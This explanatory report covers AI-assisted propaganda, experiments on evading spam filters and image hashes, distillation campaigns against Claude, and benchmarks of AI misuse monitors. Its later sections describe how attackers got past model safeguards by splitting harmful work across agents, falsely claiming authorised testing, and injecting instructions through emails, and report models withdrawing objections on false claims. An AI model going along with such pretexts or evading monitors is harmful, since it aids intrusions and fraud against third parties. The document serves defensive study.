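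AI has made propaganda easier to produce. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that it had increased the speed and scale of campaigns, although researchers had also expected it to make them more sophisticated. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia. The site published more after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. These results don't show whether more people read the articles or changed their minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treated the effect on public opinion as an open question.

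Fear of influence campaigns can help the people who sell them. On the Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, called this a feedback loop and said that collective fear helps explain why so many contractors are in the business. Reports that exaggerate a campaign's power may therefore make these campaigns easier to sell.

Some recent campaigns did reach beyond their own accounts. The Iranian network, for example, had 79,400 followers, although that figure doesn't show how many were real people or how many saw the posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian operation with fake journalists and a Russian one with a front research centre in Latin America. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False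 Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

AI probably wasn't the main reason for the Russian operation's reach. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Checking the employees' identities would have revealed nothing, because they were real people working in good faith. The internal reports need careful reading, since operators have a reason to exaggerate their success to superiors.

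A common objection to the evidence of low reach is that companies may mostly catch the weaker campaigns. Suppose 100 careless campaigns reach 1,000 people each, and ten careful ones reach a million each. If investigators find 80 of the careless campaigns and one careful one, the campaigns they know about reach an average of about 13,000 people, while the average for all 110 is about 92,000.

These numbers are invented, but some activity does become public without a platform's investigation. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents linked the Chinese company GoLaxy to AI-assisted influence work in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The leak supports the idea that the public record is incomplete, but it doesn't show that GoLaxy reached more people than the campaigns companies have exposed.

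The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because larger campaigns are easier to notice. Which effect is stronger probably depends on where investigators look. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' internal reports because the operators had written them with ChatGPT, whereas a social network would have seen only the public posts. Operators who write their own reports, or run a model on their own computers, leave no such record with an AI company.

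## Laboratory tests of spam filters and image hashes

In a laboratory, researchers can see every attempt to get past a filter, including successful ones, which may never appear in a company's records. They can also decide what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### People against a spam filter

For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) hired 265 people through a website for small paid jobs. In each task, a participant had 20 attempts to rewrite a spam or phishing email so that it passed a filter but stayed close to the original. After each attempt, participants learned whether the filter had blocked the message. If it hadn't, they received a score that was higher the less they had changed. Their best score determined their pay, which ranged from $1 to $5. Participants completed 482 tasks, at most two each.

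The filter looked for 500 telltale words and was about 91% accurate. In some randomly chosen tasks, the researchers reversed a random 10% of its decisions. This cut participants' average score from 26.9 to 20.3 and raised the share of blocked messages from 77% to 82%.

The second result is surprising, because reversals help the sender when a filter blocks most messages. If participants had written the same messages as before, the reversals would have lowered the blocked share from 77% to about 72%. It was 82%, so the proportion of messages that would have passed without reversals must have fallen from 23% to about 10%.

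These figures also help explain why noise spoils learning. About 18% of messages got through the noisy filter, and roughly half of those passed only because of a reversal. A participant who built on a successful message therefore had about an even chance of copying one the filter would normally block. Ke and colleagues also found a lasting effect, with the odds of a later message being blocked rising by about half for each earlier reversal.

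However, adding noise by randomly reversing 10% of decisions would lower this filter's accuracy from 91% to about 83%, and a more accurate filter would lose more. At its high threshold, the imaginary mail service described earlier wrongly flagged 50 of 99,900 harmless messages a day, and random reversals at this rate would raise that to about 10,000. For this reason, Ke and colleagues recommend adding only a little noise. An operator might do less harm by randomising only borderline decisions, but the experiment didn't test that.

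Noise also doesn't fix the filter's underlying weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes a similar point about defences that disrupt an attacker's usual search method. It examined nine published defences against deliberately altered inputs and circumvented the seven that relied on such disruption.

Ke and colleagues found that emails were harder to disguise when the filter's list covered more of their words, which is another obstacle for participants that doesn't require wrong decisions. Designers often shorten such lists to keep a filter simple, which may make it easier to evade. However, the comparison used only ten emails, and they may have differed in other ways.

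### Two verdicts on image hashes

Services use perceptual hashes as fingerprints to recognise known pictures, but researchers disagree about how well these hashes withstand deliberate changes to the pictures. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five hashes, including Meta's PDQ, and reported that an attacker could alter more than 99.9% of pictures to escape matching while preserving their content.

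Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They found all three notably robust under limits they considered realistic, and criticised earlier work for ignoring those limits.

| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 in each of ten rounds | 100 |
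| What the attacker can see | The hash of any picture, and the matching threshold | The hash of any picture |
| Queries per picture | Unlimited in principle, up to 8 million in the test | Up to 5,000 |
| Visible damage | As little as the attack could manage, with no fixed limit | A typical change of less than 10% of the brightness range per pixel |
| Best success rate against PDQ | 100% | 1% |

The damage limit explains only part of the difference. Even at the loosest threshold in the Imperial test, 73% of the pictures altered to escape PDQ had changed by no more than about 10% per pixel. The query count probably matters more. The Imperial attack typically needed hundreds of thousands of queries for each picture.

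Whether an attacker can make that many queries depends on where the hash runs. Jain and colleagues studied proposals to scan pictures on people's phones before encryption, and assumed that a phone's owner could run the hash as often as necessary without the company seeing the results. A social network that checks uploads on its own servers can keep the hash secret, so an uploader may learn only whether the picture stays online.

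However, *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on phones, cites an attack that worked against server-side matching with a limited number of queries. It also says that a change that defeats one hash is likely to defeat many others. A service's limit on queries therefore offers less protection if an attacker has access to a similar hash elsewhere.

Madden and colleagues' results also differ greatly between hashes. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed more than about 30% of the bits in the hash. Their best attack succeeded against 92% of pictures with PhotoDNA, 28% with NeuralHash and 1% with PDQ, so PDQ could reasonably be called robust in this test, but PhotoDNA could not. With a threshold of 10%, the best success rates would be 100% for PhotoDNA, 99% for NeuralHash and 64% for PDQ. How robust a hash is therefore depends on the threshold that the service uses.

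An attacker who doesn't mind visible damage may not need any queries. In a separate test without a damage limit, one ordinary type of edit got 96% to 100% of 1,000 pictures past each of the three hashes, while two other types got none past. Some people who re-uploaded the Christchurch video had filmed it off a television, so they evidently accepted lower image quality.

Madden and colleagues also tried randomness as a defence. Randomly reversing 10% of the bits in each hash cut the best attack's success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. As in the spam experiment, the attacker could no longer tell reliably which changes had helped. But when changing 20% of the bits was enough to escape detection, the best attack on PhotoDNA still succeeded 99% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary copies a service would miss with these noisier hashes.

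Another defence is to add altered versions to the list of known pictures, as Facebook did after the Christchurch attack. Jain and colleagues tested whether this would help by making 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions' hashes differed from one another by about the matching threshold, so listing one version would often fail to catch another. This defence suited the Christchurch video better because many people uploaded the same versions.

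### False matches

A service can make evasion harder by accepting looser matches, but it then flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated the number of false matches on WhatsApp, using a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion pictures a day and a list of 100,000 known images. PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million pictures a day at the strictest of three thresholds, 130 million at the middle one and 1.6 billion at the loosest. Across the five hashes, the estimates at the loosest threshold ranged from 660 million to 3.3 billion a day.

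They also considered flagging an account only after several matches. In their model, every user sent 1,000 pictures, and 100 of each offender's pictures were illegal ones altered to escape detection. Offenders and innocent users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because an altered picture was about as likely as an innocent picture to match something on the list.

These estimates come from a general collection of pictures that excluded faces. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) looked for accidental matches among 202,599 photographs of celebrities. NeuralHash produced 12 matches between clearly different photographs. PhotoDNA produced one at the stricter of two thresholds that earlier research had recommended, and 32 at the looser one. Neither produced any in a set of pictures without people. Apple told the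 researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

The researchers compared their findings with an official estimate that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion, and concluded that the true rate was many orders of magnitude higher. But their rate is the share of photographs that match any other photograph in the set, which rises as the set grows. The photographs form about 20 billion pairs, so one match is a rate of about one in 20 billion comparisons. If the official estimate also refers to comparisons, a set this size would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. The 32 matches at the looser threshold would still contradict the estimate.

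If the estimate refers to pictures instead, even one match among 202,599 is far too many. The report that introduced the estimate gave no derivation, so it isn't clear which reading is right.

At the stricter threshold's rate of one false match in 20 billion comparisons, a service that checked 100 million innocent uploads a day against a list of ten million pictures would get about 50,000 false matches a day. The earlier example, which assumed one in a trillion, gave about 1,000. The looser threshold would give about 1.6 million. The estimate for the stricter threshold depends on a single match, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Both thresholds' estimates assume that uploads resemble celebrity portraits, which are probably more alike than most pictures.

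PhotoDNA also missed many undisguised copies. The set contained at least 4,629 photographs that were identical or nearly identical to others. PhotoDNA failed to match 24% of these at the stricter threshold and 18% at the looser one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to real abuse images, and they acknowledge that error rates for those may be somewhat lower.

### How often attackers use these methods

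Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued in 2025 that most companies don't need to harden their models against laboratory-style attacks. Hardening usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and attackers often have easier options. If all errors are equally costly and training costs nothing extra, hardening pays for itself only when:

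accuracy lost < share of inputs that are attacks × original accuracy

If a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening it improves overall accuracy only if the loss on ordinary inputs is less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the hardened one handles attacks as well as any other input. Adding noise to the spam filter lowered its accuracy by about eight points, so by the same formula, attacks would need to make up at least 9% of its mail for the noise to help. Spam could exceed that share, but the noise stopped only some of it, and blocking legitimate mail usually does more harm than letting spam through.

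Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real attacks and found that several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company. The clearest crime was a fraud that took $77 million from a Chinese government tax system by deceiving its facial recognition. They suggest that stronger identity checks would have prevented much of the fraud without a hardened model. They make exceptions to their general argument for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because attackers have more to gain from them. They also consider it realistic that people with limited access to a model could evade it, and they expect laboratory-style attacks to become more attractive as companies close off easier routes.

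Some field evidence supports the claim that these attacks are rare. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by the kind of calculated changes that researchers study. Computing gradients means working out mathematically which changes to an input would most affect a model's score.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, it gave uncertain scores to 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers inspected a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. The sample would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because that page would have received a confident "harmless" score. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't yet prove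 their claim about real attackers.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for programs that detect network intrusions. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of known cases, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Attackers often evade filters by simpler means. Yuan, Hao and colleagues note in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that real phishing pages get past working detectors. Spammers' templates and the Christchurch re-uploads also got past filters without anyone needing to calculate the best change. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A limit of 5,000 queries, like the one Madden and colleagues used, wouldn't have stopped either team.

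The 99.9% success rate at Imperial is therefore a poor guide to how many banned pictures get past a social network's filter, because it applies to an attacker with unlimited access to the hash. Many real uploaders have less access and less skill, but they may also be willing to damage the picture to get it through.

### One attacker at a time

In almost all these tests, each attacker works alone, so the tests measure the effects of variation, not coordination. The participants in the spam experiment worked separately, and the attacks on image hashes altered each picture without using other accounts.

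Fifty people with 20 attempts each could share 1,000 results. Random noise in the filter's decisions would also protect it less if they could compare results for the same message. When each decision has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, the majority of five decisions is wrong less than 1% of the time. A filter could prevent this by always making the same decision about the same message, but then a legitimate message blocked by chance would stay blocked.

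A group's repeated attempts would also give a service more evidence. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam filter are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that learn from repeated queries, and the system delays its verdict. The filter in the spam experiment had no such layers and kept no record of earlier attempts. A test of coordination would have to let the attackers share results and let the filter connect their attempts.

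## Case reports from AI companies on misuse across accounts

AI companies keep records that let them link accounts after misuse has occurred, and they publish reports on some of the groups they find. Many of these groups wanted to copy a company's model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic doesn't allow other laboratories to distil its model, Claude, and doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

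### Sixteen million exchanges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main interests | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
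| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies the text of a request. Anthropic didn't publish which metadata it used, perhaps because the laboratories could then have changed it. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

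DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, which Anthropic took as a sign of load balancing. Load balancing spreads requests across accounts so that more get through and the work continues if one account fails. But a central schedule for spreading the requests can leave common timing, which SynchroTrap looked for on Facebook. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made its hundreds of accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

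Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch to a new model on its first day, so a fast switch is useful evidence only about accounts that already have something else in common.

One of the prompts, which Anthropic gives in approximate form, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability, and this pattern revealed the campaign. The wording varied but the structure stayed much the same, as in template spam.

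Repetition alone would be weak evidence, since Khilar's detectors also flagged harmless groups whose accounts behaved alike. Shared payments and metadata make the evidence much stronger, but Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for the three signals combined, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate customers look similar.

The laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That reseller replaced accounts that Anthropic banned and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Mixing weakens the campaign's statistical signal, so a service may find the reseller long before it can tell what any particular customer is doing.

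### Replies from China

Moonshot responded most directly to an accusation about a later model, Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026).

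Randy Xia, another member of the Moonshot team, wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have needed to distil, train and release a leading model in about 15 days. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports the remark, which included a joke about the Guinness records.

This is a reasonable objection to the idea that K3 was built mainly on Fable. But the 15-day figure may be too low. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Anthropic was restoring access to Fable at the start of July, after the US government lifted export controls, so some customers must have had it earlier. The objection also doesn't rule out that Moonshot copied from older Claude models.

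Others doubted the claim. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence. Dean Ball of OpenAI publicly criticised K3 but accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance, according to 李.

China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* calls this the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations about K3. In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

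Much of this dispute is about how good the resulting models are and why, which account records can't settle. The records can show who was probably sending the requests, and a competitor has given Anthropic some support on that point. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

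### Campaigns after February

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | over 3,500 at the peak | about 860 at the peak |
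| Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period | about 6 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | not given | unknown |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | about 13 |

Moonshot's average covers almost 300,000 requests that it relayed in the ten-day period, and Zhipu's covers about 771,000 exchanges used to extract Claude's reasoning. Individual accounts may have differed widely from these averages. Even so, a daily limit strict enough to stop accounts that send six requests each would make the service useless for most honest customers. The same limit might have greatly hindered Alibaba, at least until it bought more accounts.

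The Alibaba figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic had earlier given a smaller total. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one for the later figures by about five weeks. Traffic may have risen sharply in June and July, or Anthropic may have recognised more of it later. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

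Some of the newer traffic was also harder to recognise from its text. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and then kept exchanges for training. Ordinary users had written these requests, so their text looked ordinary. This amounts to perfect imitation, which the square root law excludes, and a monitor would have to rely on metadata or on whatever the laboratory added to the request.

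When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so accounts from the same reseller may serve different customers. In a separate case, Anthropic found that an account that looked like one user was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated this account as one person would have combined these customers' histories.

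### An espionage operation in small tasks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that relied on task splitting, whereas the copying campaigns mostly needed volume. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

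Human operators chose the targets. Their software divided each operation into technical jobs, such as checking a system for weaknesses or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole operation and combined the results. The operators approved the main steps but did only an estimated 10% to 20% of the work.

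The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for genuine cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Professional testers do most of the same things with the system owner's permission, so a model given this story may agree to quite a large task in one piece. This makes it hard to say how much the operators gained by splitting up the work.

Anthropic said little about how it linked the sessions. It wrote that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and it estimated Claude's share of the work from tempo, request volumes and activity patterns. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, too fast for a person, so software must have been sending them. But many honest customers also run automated software, so speed alone can't have been enough to identify an attack.

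The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. Claude had written detailed notes for the operators, recording the systems it had found and the passwords it had collected, so that work could resume after a break. Notes like these could help an investigator connect sessions, although Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. Anthropic says its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

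Anthropic detected the campaign, but only after a few of the targets had been breached. A slower operation with fewer targets would have produced less of the sustained activity that led to the detection. Anthropic's account doesn't give enough detail to estimate how much slower the operation would have had to be to avoid detection.

### What hackers typed

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied hackers' prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools leave on a user's computer. The hackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

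Several people in the logs split risky work across sessions and files, which Cisco Talos considered effective. One set of tools divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the whole objective. The researchers found little or no sign that the models had resisted. Splitting was one of several simple methods, none of which involved sophisticated disguise. False claims to own the targeted equipment were among the most common, and people often described their work as a hacking contest or authorised research.

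In one case, a man building a bulk-mail system asked whether it was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up. He then claimed that the addresses came from an old website of his, and the model withdrew its objection, although the files it was working with indicated that they came from elsewhere. The model failed to check his claim against evidence within a single conversation, and linking accounts wouldn't have prevented that.

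In another case, memory of the same person's earlier sessions might have helped. The logs covered 64 sessions by an operator who presented the work as security testing. The operator acknowledged that a shared server didn't belong to the target, but password tests against that server appear later in the logs. A monitor that stored the acknowledgment could have compared it with the later tests without information about any other account.

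The models didn't always comply. Some asked for written permission, and one repeatedly objected to a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after building the basic version. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people whose job is to find security flaws.

The sample favours careless people, since careful ones don't leave their logs publicly accessible. Careful people may split tasks more often, or more cleanly. Cisco Talos doesn't give a count for each method. A log on the user's computer records how the model answered, but it may not record whether the AI company later connected the account to others and banned it. The study is therefore better evidence about which requests models will fulfil than about monitors that work across accounts.

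### Linking accounts and checking identities

Anthropic's main response to the copying campaigns has been to look for the organisation behind a group of accounts, instead of banning them one by one. It combines metadata with classifiers for suspicious requests. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. (Controlled experiments give a better idea of how well monitors that join accounts perform.)

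A rule about who may use a service is sometimes easier to enforce than a rule about content. In May 2026, Anthropic banned two accounts involved in toxin research for breaking its regional restrictions. Its biological classifier had allowed most of the work by design, since similar research can lead to painkillers. Meta similarly decided to remove influence campaigns for deceiving people about who was posting.

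Clio, a tool that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, sorts conversations by what people are doing instead of who they are. It has Claude summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and gives analysts a description of each group. Anthropic said this helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no conversation broke its rules when read alone. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few people, so it could miss a small campaign, as SynchroTrap could.

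Identity checks are meant to limit the reseller's supply of accounts. Anthropic can now require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it had already tightened verification for the programmes that fraudsters exploited most, which were those for students, security researchers and start-ups.

Uren explains why this may not be enough. He describes suppliers who provide foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of the Chinese grey market. If forgery fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. The check correctly confirms that the person exists, but somebody else uses the account. Despite these costs, Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers exploit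 free trial credits, share subscriptions and sell records of their customers' conversations.

Companies also exchange technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and domains a group uses, because each company may see only part of an operation. In the dating-app case in Anthropic's September report, a Chinese studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on over 20 apps and told users they were talking to people. Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid workers and made pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and shared details of the apps with Apple and Google.

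Without such exchanges, a group can switch to another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The US government promised in April 2026 to help companies share information about distillation, but Uren expected official efforts to have little effect on such a profitable market.

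Some defences work without identifying which accounts are linked. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its answers less useful as training data no matter who collects them. Honest customers also see less of how the model reached its answer.

### Privacy and mistaken bans

To link accounts, a company has to keep and compare information about people who have mostly done nothing wrong. In the February cases, this went as far as identifying individual researchers. A less obvious problem is that the people investigated may have no agreement with the company. In the September report, Anthropic describes an engineer at a Chinese state company whose requests contained live passwords, and a user, probably connected with the Chinese army, who uploaded surveillance records of one person. Both thought they were using Moonshot's model, but Anthropic's investigators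 examined their requests closely enough to describe them in public.

In Anthropic's defence, Moonshot had sent it the data, and nobody might have learned of that if Anthropic hadn't investigated. But a company with worse intentions could inspect data in the same way, as could a government that demanded access. Reporting only groups to analysts, as Clio does, reduces the exposure but can't remove it, since somebody must eventually identify the accounts to ban them.

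A related dispute is how long to keep data. Some business customers arrange for an AI company not to store their requests, which protects trade secrets but also prevents the company from comparing those requests later. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement as one way state-linked researchers got around its controls. It argues that access to its most capable biological tools should require data retention and evidence about the user's institution. These requirements are easier to justify for a small group of specialists than for all chatbot users.

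Mistaken bans happen mainly because honest accounts far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and a linking system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 10,000 honest ones, so if the service banned every flagged account, about 31% of the bans would be mistakes. People who share an office network, a payment card or a piece of software are more likely than others to be banned by mistake.

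Asking flagged users for identification before banning them adds a second check, like the second classifier in Anthropic's two-stage system. Honest users who lack a suitable document or don't want to share one still lose access. Enforcement can also harm legitimate companies, because resellers use API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) stolen from them. Blocking a stolen key stops the thief but can interrupt the company's own service.

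Bans on resellers also affect professors, students and hobbyists, who according to Uren are among the resellers' customers. Anthropic's regional rules exclude these people whether or not they help anyone copy a model, so such bans aren't mistakes from the company's point of view. But because of these bans, the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much copying Anthropic has stopped.

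### What the companies can't see

An AI company sees only its own part of an operation. Resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds, which is one reason Anthropic asks cloud providers for help. In the espionage case, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. People can also switch to models that no company monitors. After a model refused one hacker's requests, Cisco Talos watched the hacker switch to an uncensored model and continue with considerable success.

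Companies also publish only some of the cases they find. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Published cases can show that a method works in practice and, if the attribution is right, that a campaign reached at least a certain size. Like SynchroTrap's counts, they don't give recall. The five totals for later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they don't show that copying grew twelvefold after February, because better detection would also raise the number.

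The selection of cases affects which signals look useful. A company that searches for shared payment methods will find campaigns that shared them. A laboratory that paid for every account separately would be less likely to appear in the report, so readers might conclude that copying campaigns nearly always share payment methods.

Outsiders also have to take much of the attribution on trust. Anthropic published its conclusions and totals but not the metadata behind them. It also has an interest in the accusations because it competes with the accused laboratories and supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In February Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't establish that. An independent auditor with access to the records could check who ran the accounts, but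 measuring the effect on a model would require evidence from the laboratory that trained it.

Some copying requires no suspicious account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also used Claude to write the software that processed them, which is probably how Anthropic found out. If a laboratory bought the same records but wrote the software without Claude, Anthropic would have no accounts to link to the copying.

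## Controlled experiments on AI monitors

Since 2025, researchers have planted misuse and measured how much of it AI monitors catch when given one conversation, one user's history or the traffic of many accounts.

### One conversation

A split task is easiest to catch when someone sends all its parts in a single conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into parts that look harmless. The tasks include work for AI agents, requests for images and ordinary questions. The split versions succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, another benchmark, found that agents refuse harmful tasks much more often when given them whole than in parts.

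The paper proposes a sequential monitor, a kind of defence it calls "surprisingly easy". A small language model checks the first request alone, then the first two together, and so on as each new request arrives, so it can detect when they begin to add up to something harmful. The monitor stopped 93% of attacks, more than o3-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model) or Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier from Meta), and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

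An operator can't tell from the 93% how many harmless conversations the monitor would interrupt. In October 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested similar monitors, allowing each to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. It used 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from the same dataset, and the harmful ones typically had seven parts. A language model played the agent, so monitors could read its replies and actions as well as the user's requests.

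| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall | First flag came at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first step picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped. But the monitor that read only the latest message still caught 78% of the harmful tasks, so most of them must have contained at least one step that looked bad on its own. Sun and colleagues considered a harder case, in which every part is something ordinary users also send.

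In the last column, the right time starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the final goal. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. An early flag still stops the task, which may be enough for an operator who only wants to prevent harm, but it can also mean that the monitor is reacting to the subject rather than to anything the agent has done. Many early flags concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

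A false-positive limit of 10% is very loose for a public service. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and a monitor had 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, only about 1% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. By comparison, Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in total.

In a second set of tests, the harmful instruction came from something the agent read, such as an email, instead of from the user. The monitor that judged requests did little better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's actions caught more than 99% of these attacks. Agents read text from many sources besides the user, so a monitor for them should probably judge actions, even if that slightly lowers its recall on split tasks.

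### One user's history

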